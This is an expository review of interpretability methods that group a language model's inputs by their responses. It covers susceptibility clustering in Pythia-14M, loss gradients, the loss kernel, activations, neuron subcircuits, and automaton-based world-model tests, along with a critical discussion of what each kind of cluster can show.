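Before comparing rows, Gordon and colleagues centre and rescale the columns as usual, then subtract each row's mean from it. With three components, subtracting the row mean would turn both (5, 6, 7) and (1, 2, 3) into (−1, 0, 1). This removes the tendency of all components to respond to an input together and leaves the differences between components. That tendency is strong, since a single principal component accounts for 71 per cent of the variance in the data.

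The next step turns the rows into a graph. Each input is a node, with edges to the 45 inputs whose rows are nearest to its own. The weight of an edge between inputs a and b is

exp( −d² / (σₐσ_b) ),

where d is the distance between their rows and σ is an input's distance to its 45th nearest neighbour. An edge between identical rows has a weight of 1, and the weight falls as the distance grows. Dividing by the two σ's makes the scale local. The same distance counts as close in a sparse region and as far in a crowded one.

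### Finding a group with few edges leading out

A good cluster in such a graph has many edges inside it and few leading out. The *conductance* of a group measures this by dividing the total weight of the edges that leave the group by the total degree of its nodes. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges. (If the group makes up more than half of the graph, the divisor is the total degree of the remaining nodes.) Conductance lies between 0 and 1, and is about 1 for a random group of inputs.

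In a graph where every edge has weight 1, four nodes that are all connected to each other have six edges among them. If two more edges lead out of the group, the total degree of its nodes is 2 × 6 + 2 = 14, because each internal edge adds to the degree of two nodes in the group and each outgoing edge adds to the degree of one. The group's conductance is 2/14, or about 0.14.

Computing the conductance of every possible group among the 780,000 inputs is infeasible, so Gordon and colleagues adapt an existing method that searches around one input, the seed. The method uses *personalised PageRank*, a variant of the score that Google developed to rank web pages. It models a walker who moves at random from node to node, taking heavier edges more often, and who jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at every step. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.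 If the seed lies in a group with few edges leading out, the walker tends to stay inside it, so the other members get high scores.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by score and computes the conductance of the first node, the first two, the first three and so on. It keeps the group with the lowest conductance. Suppose the four nodes above rank highest and both outgoing edges belong to the fourth.

| Group | Edges leading out | Total degree | Conductance |
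|---|---|---|---|
| First three nodes | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| First four nodes | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |
| First five nodes | 10 | 24 | 0.42 |

The fifth node in this example has ten edges, only one of which leads to the group. The conductance is lowest at four nodes, so the search limits the group to those four.

### Removing and repeating

Most of the inputs the algorithm picks first lie in a large, dense mass, and a search from one of them finds no natural boundary. Gordon and colleagues therefore remove inputs as they go. They pick a seed at random from the remaining inputs, run the search, and do one of three things with the best group.

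1. If it contains more than 99 per cent of the nodes that received a score, they conclude that the seed lies in the dense mass and remove all of these nodes from consideration.
2. If it contains fewer than 20 nodes, they treat the seed as an isolated point and remove only the seed.
3. Otherwise, they record the group as a cluster and remove its members.

They repeat this until less than 0.1 per cent of the inputs remain. The early searches mostly remove the dense mass, and the later ones find the smaller groups around it.

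None of the rules limits the conductance itself, so a poorly separated group can still count as a cluster if its size is acceptable. The minimum size of 20 excludes rare patterns. A pattern that occurs once in every 100,000 inputs should appear about eight times in the sample, which is too few for a cluster. Cluster size also has an upper limit, because the scoring method approximates the PageRank and gives a positive score to only about 10,000 nodes. Gordon and colleagues' map of the inputs has a distinct region for full stops that end ordinary sentences, but they list no cluster for it, perhaps because it contains too many inputs.

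Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the settings make little difference to the results, but acknowledge that different settings could move the boundaries between clusters.

### What the clusters contain

The algorithm found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. They average 976 inputs each, or about 498,000 in total, so at least a third of the 780,000 inputs belong to no cluster. Most clusters concern grammar, mathematics, code or document layout. Others concern fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United", "on" after "based" and "you" after "Thank". The theory predicts these clusters because such phrases are close to absolute bigrams.

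The clusters reflect more than which token comes next. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics in markdown, a plain-text formatting convention. Several other tokens are also split between clusters by how they are used.

| Token | In one cluster | In another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication | Markdown italics |
| Opening bracket | Start of a function's argument, as in f(x) | Start of a multiple-choice label, as in (a) |
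| Dollar sign | Start of a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language | End of a formula |
| Full stop | Decimal point | End of a sentence in an algebra problem |
| 00 | Minutes in a time of day | Byte in a hexadecimal number |

Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence, and a third contains "second", "third" and "remainder" after "the" in mathematics problems. Gordon and colleagues contrast these clusters with earlier ones based on loss gradients, where most clusters involved a single predicted token.

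They conclude that Pythia-14M treats the different variable names as equivalent, but their full list of clusters supports only a weaker claim. After a multiplication sign, s and t have their own cluster, and z has another. If the network treated all the letters alike in this position, they should be in one cluster. Either the response still depends partly on the letter, or the algorithm has divided one group into several.

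### Clusters that follow one another

Some clusters correspond to successive steps in a longer pattern. The clearest example is HTML, the language of web pages. A link in HTML has the form `<a href="address">text</a>`, and nearly every part of that form has clusters.

1. The opening `<` has four clusters.
2. Tag names, such as `a`, `div` and `li`, have three.
3. The attribute names `class` and `href` have one each, and the `="` that follows them has another.
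4. The `>` that completes the opening tag has three.
5. The `</` that begins the closing tag has two.
6. The name inside the closing tag has one.
7. The final `>` has three, two of which also contain the `>` of opening tags.

Gordon and colleagues call two clusters linked if the contexts of inputs in one often contain inputs from the other. For example, to predict the name in a closing tag, a network needs the name in the opening tag, which was the predicted token of an earlier input. The definition of modes doesn't capture such links, because it fixes the length of the context in advance.

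They describe similar sequences of clusters for blocks of code, LaTeX formulas and multiple-choice questions. Mathematics problems have clusters for "Let" or "Suppose", then for the names of variables, then for "Calculate" or "What is", and then for the answers "True" and "False". In HTML and code, the clusters mostly concern the form of the text rather than its content. But an HTML page has to contain these pieces in this order, so the order of the clusters alone isn't evidence that the network has connected parts for handling them.

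### Labels and how far to trust them

Gordon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, write a short description of each cluster, then reviewed the descriptions by hand. A few clusters have no useful description. One is labelled "Not clear", and another contains full stops "playing various roles except the end of a sentence".

To test whether the clusters were coherent, they judged whether 30 randomly chosen inputs from each of 12 clusters fitted the cluster's theme. In seven clusters, more than 90 per cent did. Only one cluster, of capital letters at the start of names and abbreviations, had fewer than 75 per cent that clearly fitted. The inputs that did not fit were often related to the theme, such as years and the word "date" in a cluster of months and seasons.

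These scores leave out unclear inputs. For a cluster of dashes, the judges marked 25 inputs as fitting, two as not fitting and three as unclear. The reported score was 25 out of 27, or 93 per cent, but counting the unclear inputs as failures would give 83 per cent. Gordon and colleagues also chose only some of the 12 clusters at random from the 510. They picked others for the variety of their tokens or as good examples of grammar or meaning.

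The test measures whether the inputs in a cluster fit its label, but not whether inputs outside the cluster fit it too, and often many do. The cluster labelled "Prepositions" has 7,071 members, but at least five other clusters also consist mainly of prepositions. A label can therefore be accurate for nearly every member without explaining why the cluster includes these inputs and excludes similar ones.

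Other evidence suggests that the clusters are not just artifacts of the algorithm. About half of them match a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, small automata whose structure researchers know in advance. They clustered whole machines rather than inputs, and found that the machines group by whether the strings they accept and the strings they reject pass through separate states.

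### Inputs with more than one reason

The most fundamental difficulty is that the algorithm assigns each input to at most one cluster, even though the theory's formula represents every input as a mixture of responses to many pairs of patterns.

In `<a href="address">text</a>`, HTML requires a tag name after `</`, and copying the name from the opening tag gives `a`. The model could use different components to predict that a tag name comes next and to copy the right one. The input's row in the response matrix would contain the sum of both responses, but the algorithm can record only that the input belongs with other closing tags.

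Induction patterns raise the same problem more generally. Any pair of tokens can repeat, so an input that follows an induction pattern may also be a noun, a variable name or a piece of code. Gordon and colleagues' classification of the clusters has headings for grammar, mathematics, code, formatting and fixed phrases, but none for induction. Yet in Baker and colleagues' smaller model, a principal component of the response matrix corresponded to the induction circuit. A principal component is a direction, and an input can lie partly along several directions at once. A pattern that many kinds of input share may therefore appear clearly as a direction without forming a cluster.

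Gordon and colleagues suggest *dictionary learning* as a way to recover more structure. Dictionary learning looks for a list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, such that each row is approximately a sum of a few of them:

χ(x, y) ≈ Σ cₖ(x, y) dₖ, with most of the coefficients cₖ equal to zero.

This has the same form as the formula for modes. The directions would replace the responses χᵢⱼ, and the coefficients would replace the propensities. The second `a` in the link could then have one coefficient for closing tags and another for copying.

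They suggest this mainly for larger models, where the same algorithm finds fewer clusters, possibly because a network that responds to more modes has more mixed rows. They have not yet tried it. The method would remove the limit of one group per input, but an analyst would have to decide how many directions to allow in total and how many each row may use. It would also have to find what may be hundreds of directions in rows of only 32 numbers, so some rows could have several equally sparse descriptions.

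## What other responses can inputs be grouped by?

Researchers can also group inputs by the continuations they allow, by how their losses change with the weights, or by the activations they produce. Two inputs may be alike on one measure and differ on another, so what researchers can conclude from a cluster depends on the response they choose. The oldest version of the idea comes from formal language theory, where the groups are exact and a theorem establishes what they mean.

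### Grouping strings by what can follow them

A formal language is a set of strings over some alphabet, such as all strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. The strings "b" and "abba" belong to this language, but "ab" does not. A finite automaton recognises such a language by reading a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepting or rejecting the string according to the state it ends in.

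Two strings x and y are equivalent with respect to a language if, for every continuation z, the language contains both xz and yz or neither. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when this relation divides all strings into finitely many classes. The classes are the states of the smallest automaton that recognises the language, and that automaton is unique apart from the names of its states.

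In the example, the number of a's in xz is the number in x plus the number in z. For a given z, whether the total is even therefore depends only on whether x has an even number. Two strings that both have an even number of a's get the same verdict whenever the same z follows both, and so do two strings that both have an odd number. A string with an even number and a string with an odd number get different verdicts when nothing follows. There are two classes, which give the following automaton.

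| Current state | After reading a | After reading b | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Odd | Even | Accept |
| Odd | Even | Odd | Reject |

The definition is as identifiable as a definition can be, because everyone who applies it to this language gets the same two classes.

Language models produce probabilities, so their inputs need to be grouped by probabilities instead of verdicts. In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield treat two pasts as equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after both, and they call the resulting classes *causal states*. They prove that no coarser grouping of pasts predicts the future equally well.

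The definition compares whole futures because two pasts can have the same next symbol but different later ones. For example, if a source repeats the sequence a, b, a, c forever, the next symbol after either b or c is always a. The symbol after that is c if the past ended in b, and b if it ended in c, so these pasts belong to different causal states.

In a trained network, two contexts almost never have exactly the same probabilities for every continuation, so nearly every context would form its own class. Requiring only that the probabilities be close doesn't divide contexts into classes, because A may be close to B and B to C while A and C are far apart. Someone then has to choose the boundaries, so the classes lose the uniqueness that made the theorem attractive.

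### Testing a model against a known automaton

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoid this problem by studying worlds whose automaton they already know, such as board games and street maps. They define a model as accepting a continuation if it gives each token in the continuation a probability above a small threshold. They then use two tests to check whether the model groups sequences as the true automaton does.

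The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both, as it should. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and uses the shortest continuations that distinguish those states. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that actually distinguish the states.

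Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why such tests are necessary. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column still has room. A model could ignore the game and always give each column a probability of one seventh. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is valid in more than 99 per cent of positions. But it cannot distinguish any two boards, so its recall is zero. It still passes the compression test perfectly, because it never distinguishes between two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

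In the same game, a difference between two boards may appear only after several moves. Vafa and colleagues describe two boards that have the same valid next moves and whose shortest distinguishing continuation is four moves long. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish them. Perfect next-token prediction would guarantee that a model has recovered the whole automaton, but nearly perfect prediction guarantees very little about how much of it the model has recovered.

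Their main experiment uses taxi rides in Manhattan. They converted the rides into turn-by-turn directions over a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on shortest routes over a map with altered distances, and some on random walks. The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were valid, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

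On the new tests, the model trained on random walks had a compression precision of 100 per cent when the test looked only one turn ahead, but 50 per cent when it allowed longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' outputs, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. The models also planned routes badly when detours forced them off their usual paths. A probe can therefore read a taxi's location from a model's activations even if the model treats two routes to the same corner as if they ended in different places.

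*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and several co-authors, examines how models generalise when they learn something new. They fine-tuned models on small additional tasks and checked whether each model made similar predictions for inputs in the same state. Models trained on the game Othello tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently. This is coarser than grouping by the true board state, and is roughly the grouping that next-move prediction rewards.

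These classes all describe the function a model computes. If two networks give the same probabilities after every context, they have the same causal states, however different they are inside. For example, one program that recognizes strings with an even number of a's might flip a switch at every a, while another counts all the a's and checks the total at the end. No continuation will distinguish the two programs. Vafa and colleagues present their tests as "model-agnostic". This is an advantage when comparing a model with a map, but it means that the tests cannot reveal the mechanism. To study the mechanism, a researcher has to measure something that depends on the weights.

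### Grouping by loss gradients

The simplest such measurement is the gradient of the loss on one input, which gives how fast that loss changes with each weight in the network. Michaud, Liu and colleagues used it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to look for what they call *quanta*, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" introduced quanta to explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow. Suppose that each input needs one quantum, and that the k-th most common quantum is needed on a share of inputs proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α. Suppose also that networks learn the most common quanta first. A network that has learnt the first n quanta then fails on the inputs that need any of the others, which make up a share roughly proportional to n^−α. The loss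 therefore falls along a smooth power law even though the network learns each quantum all at once.

To find quanta in a real model, they reasoned that two inputs that rely on the same quantum should push the weights in similar directions. They measured the similarity of two gradients g and g′ by their cosine,

g · g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖),

which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They applied this to 10,000 tokens from the Pile that a small Pythia model predicted well, and divided the tokens into 400 groups. One group contained numbers that continue a numerical sequence, and another contained newlines in text with a fixed line width. These are good examples of groups that share a reason and not only a topic.

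Marks and colleagues later adapted the clustering method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to collect thousands of model behaviours automatically, then searched for a circuit behind each. But Gordon and colleagues noted that most gradient clusters involve a single predicted token, which limits the method.

The mathematics suggests one reason. Let u_y be the vector that the network's last layer uses to score the token y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final residual stream is

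Σ p(k | x) u_k − u_y,

where k runs over the vocabulary (again leaving out a rescaling step). Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, starts from this vector and works backwards through the layers. All inputs with the same next token y share the term −u_y from the start, whatever the network did to predict it. A cluster of gradients may therefore partly reflect what the network had to output.

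The method has other weaknesses. The analyst chooses the number of groups in advance, so getting 400 groups is not evidence that the model has 400 quanta. The gradient describes only how the loss changes very close to the trained weights, where the loss on a well-predicted input may be nearly flat.

### Grouping by how losses vary together

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs over a wider region. They sample networks from the local posterior, as Baker and colleagues do, and record the loss on every input in each sample. The loss kernel is the table of covariances between these losses:

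K(z, z′) = Cov[ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w) ].

Here z and z′ are two inputs. A high covariance means that weight changes that harm one prediction tend to harm the other. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation R(z, z′) between −1 and 1.

The loss kernel closely resembles the susceptibility, except that Adam and colleagues use the loss on another input in place of the component loss. They therefore don't need to choose components, and they need sampling runs only for the whole network. But the kernel doesn't show where in the network two inputs have something in common.

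It is also a relative of the gradient method. For small changes to the weights, the loss on z is approximately ℓ(z; w*) + g · (w − w*). Substituting this into the covariance gives

K(z, z′) ≈ gᵀ Σ g′,

where Σ is the table of covariances between the weights in the sampled networks. If the weights varied equally and independently in every direction, R would be the cosine that Michaud and colleagues used. In the local posterior the weights move further in some directions than others, and the directions in which they move freely count for more. The kernel also includes the effects that the approximation leaves out, because the samples lie at a finite distance from w*.

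When two tasks use entirely separate weights, the kernel gives zero covariance between any input from one task and any input from the other. Suppose the overall loss is L₁(u) + L₂(v), where the weights u serve only the first task and the weights v only the second. The local posterior contains the exponential of this sum, which is a product of a factor for u and a factor for v. The penalty on distance from the trained weights splits in the same way, so u and v vary independently.

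Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. They gave each task its own input tokens to encourage the model to keep the tasks separate. The model reached perfect accuracy on both. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task, and drew a map that places highly correlated problems close together.

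The map has two large clusters, one for addition and one for division. A small third cluster contains divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. Covariances between addition and division problems lie in a narrow band around zero, while those within each task are much larger. The result is somewhat less impressive because the tasks have separate input tokens, so they would use different token weights even if the layers above handled them together. The near-zero covariances are better evidence than the map, since heavily shared layers would probably make the losses vary together.

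Even so, Adam and colleagues do not conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms. They say only that separate mechanisms would produce this result, and that they don't understand the model's computation well enough to check. Zero covariance doesn't always imply separate weights. Suppose the sampled networks differ in a single weight, which takes three equally likely values.

| Value of the weight | Loss on input A | Loss on input B |
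|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The average losses on A and B are 1 and 2/3, and the average of their product is also 2/3, so the covariance is zero even though both losses depend entirely on the same weight. The loss on A rises steadily with the weight, while the loss on B rises as the weight moves in either direction from its middle value, so the contributions to the covariance from the two sides cancel. A large covariance also doesn't prove that two inputs use the same weights, because the overall loss may make different weights vary together.

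Adam and colleagues also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. On the resulting map, animals lie apart from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, birds and insects have their own regions. The layout broadly follows WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy and supplies the ImageNet categories. However, some neighbouring images are not closely related in WordNet but share a texture, a colour or the angle of a line.

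The same procedure shows no coherent structure before training, so the photographs alone, or the mapping technique, probably didn't produce the regions. As training continues, animals separate from objects first, and narrower categories follow. But the labels come from the WordNet categories, so a map that agrees with WordNet shows that the model relates the classes sensibly, not how it recognises them.

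### Grouping by activations

Activations take much less computation to collect than susceptibilities or loss covariances, because each text needs only one pass through the network. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi and colleagues clustered the activations for individual words in context at different layers of BERT, an early transformer. Human annotators then labelled the clusters. Some clusters grouped words by meaning or grammar, and others by spelling, such as a shared ending.

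An activation matrix, like the response matrix, has inputs as rows. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) use one with neurons as columns in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*. They call two inputs internally similar if their rows are close, and propose comparing this similarity with how similar the inputs really are. They also interpret each column as a list of the neuron's reasons for or against a conclusion, such as "this image shows a 3".

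They tested these readings on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In one hidden layer, they picked the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against a digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. Making the network answer with a chosen digit was harder. It worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. These interventions are evidence about what the columns mean, but a similarity between two rows would need its own test, because two images could produce similar activations in a layer and still depend on different neurons in it.

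In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group inputs at several layers. They run k-means on each layer's activations, which divides them into a chosen number of clusters around central points. A new input joins the cluster with the nearest centre at each layer, and its path is the list of cluster numbers in layer order. An input in cluster 2, then cluster 5, then cluster 1 has the path 2 → 5 → 1. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suppose that inputs with the same path pass through the same intermediate concepts.

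To test this, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to tell cats from dogs using pictures with a planted clue. Nine times out of ten, cats had a red patch and dogs a blue one. The network reached 96.5 per cent accuracy on such pictures but only 54 per cent when the colours were random, so it had learnt to rely on the patch. They then clustered four of its layers, which gave 24 possible paths. Three of these paths contained all but three of the 10,000 images.

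| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The exceptions in this table show that the activations follow the patch when its colour doesn't match the animal. Only two images on the first path lack a blue patch, so at least 50 of its 52 cats had blue patches, the colour associated with dogs. Similarly, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the second path had red patches.

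The fall in accuracy when the colours became random proves that the network uses the patch to choose its answer, and that result doesn't involve any clustering. The paths alone wouldn't prove this, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use. Kroeger and Bindschaedler accordingly describe their method as giving statistical correlations, which complement the causal evidence from circuit analysis.

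Another way to judge whether paths are useful is to train a separate classifier to predict the network's answer from the path alone. On a task that sorts photographs of faces into five hair colours, the classifier matched the network about 90 per cent of the time. Adding a little noise to the photographs left 96 per cent of the cluster assignments unchanged. High scores on these tests show that paths are stable and preserve most of the information about the output, but a path could meet both conditions without corresponding to any step in the computation.

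Researchers again have to choose the number of clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler increased it until the separate classifier stopped improving much. They allowed three clusters in the final layer of the cat-and-dog network because a third group kept appearing there.

### Grouping the circuits that drive one neuron

Activations show that a neuron fired, but not what made it fire or what its firing did. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, groups inputs by these causes and effects, one neuron at a time, in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A neuron here is a single unit in the middle layer of an MLP that outputs one number.

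Their procedure has three steps.

1. They look at a neuron's activations across a range of texts.
2. In each case, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the result. These neurons form the neuron's *subcircuit* on that text.
3. They cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is one of the neuron's *modes*, meaning a distinct computational role. The word has no connection here with the modes of the training data in Gordon and colleagues' theory.

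This kind of tracing would be of little use if every activation depended on thousands of others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that a circuit of MLP neurons can be as sparse as one of sparse autoencoder features. They also built a gradient-based method for tracing such circuits.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. The rest have only a few influential modes. For instance, one neuron that responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

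The low number of modes might not be specific to neurons. Any direction in activation space will be strongly active on some texts, and those texts may well resemble one another. A clustering method may also tend to return few groups whatever its input. Tigges and colleagues therefore include baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. A low number of modes is evidence that neurons are special only if random directions have more modes, or less coherent ones.

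The number of roles a neuron has also depends on whether one looks at its causes or its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that raises the probability of "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Grouping by topic would give this neuron two unrelated roles, while grouping by effect would give it one. Subcircuits include both causes and effects, so the count depends on how much weight the clustering gives to each. Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons contribute to the output, and find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

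In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the Goodfire paper, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in another model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that the 90 per cent figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as a single thing. In one of his examples, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often responding to contexts where "boat" came next.

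The threshold matters because the clear results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If this holds generally, modes found from strong activations cover most of what a neuron does.

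It may hold less well in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep for the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 on each token, or 21.5 per cent of its neurons. The Goodfire model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons they kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent.

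The same post raises the question of whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models generally look selective partly because of routing. A router sorts the tokens before an expert receives them, so each neuron receives a narrower range of inputs. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens by k-means instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so part of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The test did not include the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and it measured selectivity rather than modes.

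Tigges and colleagues ran a further check that does not rely on counting modes. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which made the task easy. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73 per cent as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible replacement could. The descriptions evidently contain much of what matters about a neuron, but they could do so even if the boundaries between its modes were somewhat arbitrary.

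### What each kind of cluster supports

The table compares these groupings with the susceptibility clusters. The last column assumes that the measurements are accurate and that the clusters are well separated.

| What researchers group | What counts as the same response | What they can conclude from a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Strings or contexts, by their continuations | The same verdict or probability for every continuation | The function treats them alike from that point on, by whatever mechanism |
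| Inputs, by loss gradients | The same small changes to the weights lower the loss | Their losses depend on the trained weights in similar ways, perhaps because they share a next token |
| Inputs, by the loss kernel | Losses rise and fall together in nearby networks | They probably rely on shared or linked weights, in an unknown part of the network |
| Inputs, by susceptibilities | The same pattern of responses across chosen components | The chosen components respond to them in similar proportions |
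| Contexts or images, by activations | Nearby activations at one or more layers | Those layers represent them similarly, whether or not later layers use the similarity |
| Activations of one neuron, by subcircuits | Similar neurons drive the activation and use its result | The neuron has a similar role in those texts, if the tracing method is causally accurate |

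## Do the clusters reveal the model's mechanisms or only patterns in its data?

Months, prepositions and closing HTML tags are recognisable groups in text, independent of any network. Any sensitive measurement of a language model might therefore sort inputs by patterns in the text while revealing little about the model. Most clusters in Pythia-14M are groups that a linguist or a programmer might have drawn up by hand. This makes them easy to label, but one would also expect it if the clusters came mainly from the data.

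Gordon and colleagues' formula partly supports the objection that the clusters reveal only patterns in the data. An input's propensities depend only on the training data, and inputs with nearly equal propensities have similar rows in any network. But two rows can be far apart only if the network responds to a difference between the inputs. So the separation of multiplication signs from markdown asterisks is better evidence about Pythia-14M than the grouping of months with seasons.

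Even clearly separated clusters don't show how the network tells the inputs apart. If the clusters came from the text alone, they would be the same before and after training. If they reflected only what a model has learned to predict, two models with identical predictions would have identical clusters. The most convincing evidence about mechanisms would come from networks that behave alike on the same data but compute their answers differently. If the responses used for clustering also differ, neither the data nor the behaviour can explain the difference.

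### The induction circuit in four training runs

Members of the same team had already identified the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer by other methods, so Baker and colleagues could compare their results with it. For each of the model's two layers, they built a response matrix with 20,000 inputs from every dataset as rows and the layer's eight heads as columns, then applied principal component analysis to it.

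| Principal component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Weights on the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Similar on all heads |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Positive on the induction circuit, negative on the rest |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Positive on five heads, three of them already linked to bracket matching |

Some split between heads with positive and negative weights was bound to appear. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so if the first has similar weights on every head, the second must have mixed signs. The informative result is which heads fall on each side. The circuit consists of three heads in the first layer and two in the second, and choosing that many from each layer at random would give the right five about once in 1,568 attempts.

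Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The circuit uses different heads in each model.

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

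The second principal component identifies the circuit in all four runs. Patterns in the text cannot explain why head 1:0 stands out in one run and head 1:6 in another, so the response matrix must contain information about the individual network.

This doesn't settle the question for clusters, because the clustering algorithm compares rows, and shuffling the columns leaves every distance between rows unchanged. The clusters therefore don't show which heads are involved. Wang and colleagues mapped the inputs for the same four runs and found the maps strikingly similar despite the different heads. They suggest that the architecture and the data together produce a universal organisation. A sceptic could cite the same similarity as a sign that the data determine the layout.

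The small shares of variance are less of a problem than they appear. Once the first principal component is excluded, the second component accounts for about 39 per cent of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45 per cent in the second layer. The second component's weights also changed little across ten fresh samples of inputs. A separate analysis again distinguished the induction heads from the other heads in their layer. It used whole datasets instead of single inputs and included snapshots from throughout training.

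A more serious problem is that the clean split depends on analysing the layers separately. When Wang and colleagues put all 16 heads in one matrix, the second principal component had broadly positive weights in the first layer and negative ones in the second. The circuit's heads had the most positive weights only relative to the other heads in their own layers. Someone who did not already know the circuit might have thought this component showed a difference between layers.

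### Why susceptibilities and ablations disagree

The usual way to test whether a head matters for an input is to ablate it, here by replacing its output with zero, and measure how much the loss rises. Baker and colleagues compared this rise with the susceptibility, input by input, for two heads on computer code and on mathematics problems, and found negligible correlations.

This result could count against susceptibilities. If a head helps predict a token, we would expect both measurements to show some sign of it, and a measurement that was mostly noise would also fail to correlate with ablation.

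But removing a head entirely, as ablation does, can push the network far from its normal operation, and later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, which hides the head's contribution. A susceptibility depends on smaller changes to the weights and compares each input with the average. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the low correlation as a sign that susceptibilities capture something ablation misses. In one legal text, repeated phrases stood out clearly in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in its ablation effects.

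The induction result makes it unlikely that susceptibilities are mostly noise. But it concerns averages over many thousands of inputs, so it doesn't validate the susceptibility of any single input. The disagreement with ablation leaves those individual values without an independent check.

### Following the responses through training

If the text alone produced the pattern of responses, the pattern should be present from the start of training. Wang and colleagues measured the 3-million-parameter model at several points during its 50,000 training steps. After 900 steps, their map of the inputs shows little sorting into categories such as numbers, brackets and the starts of words. By the end, these categories form distinct bands.

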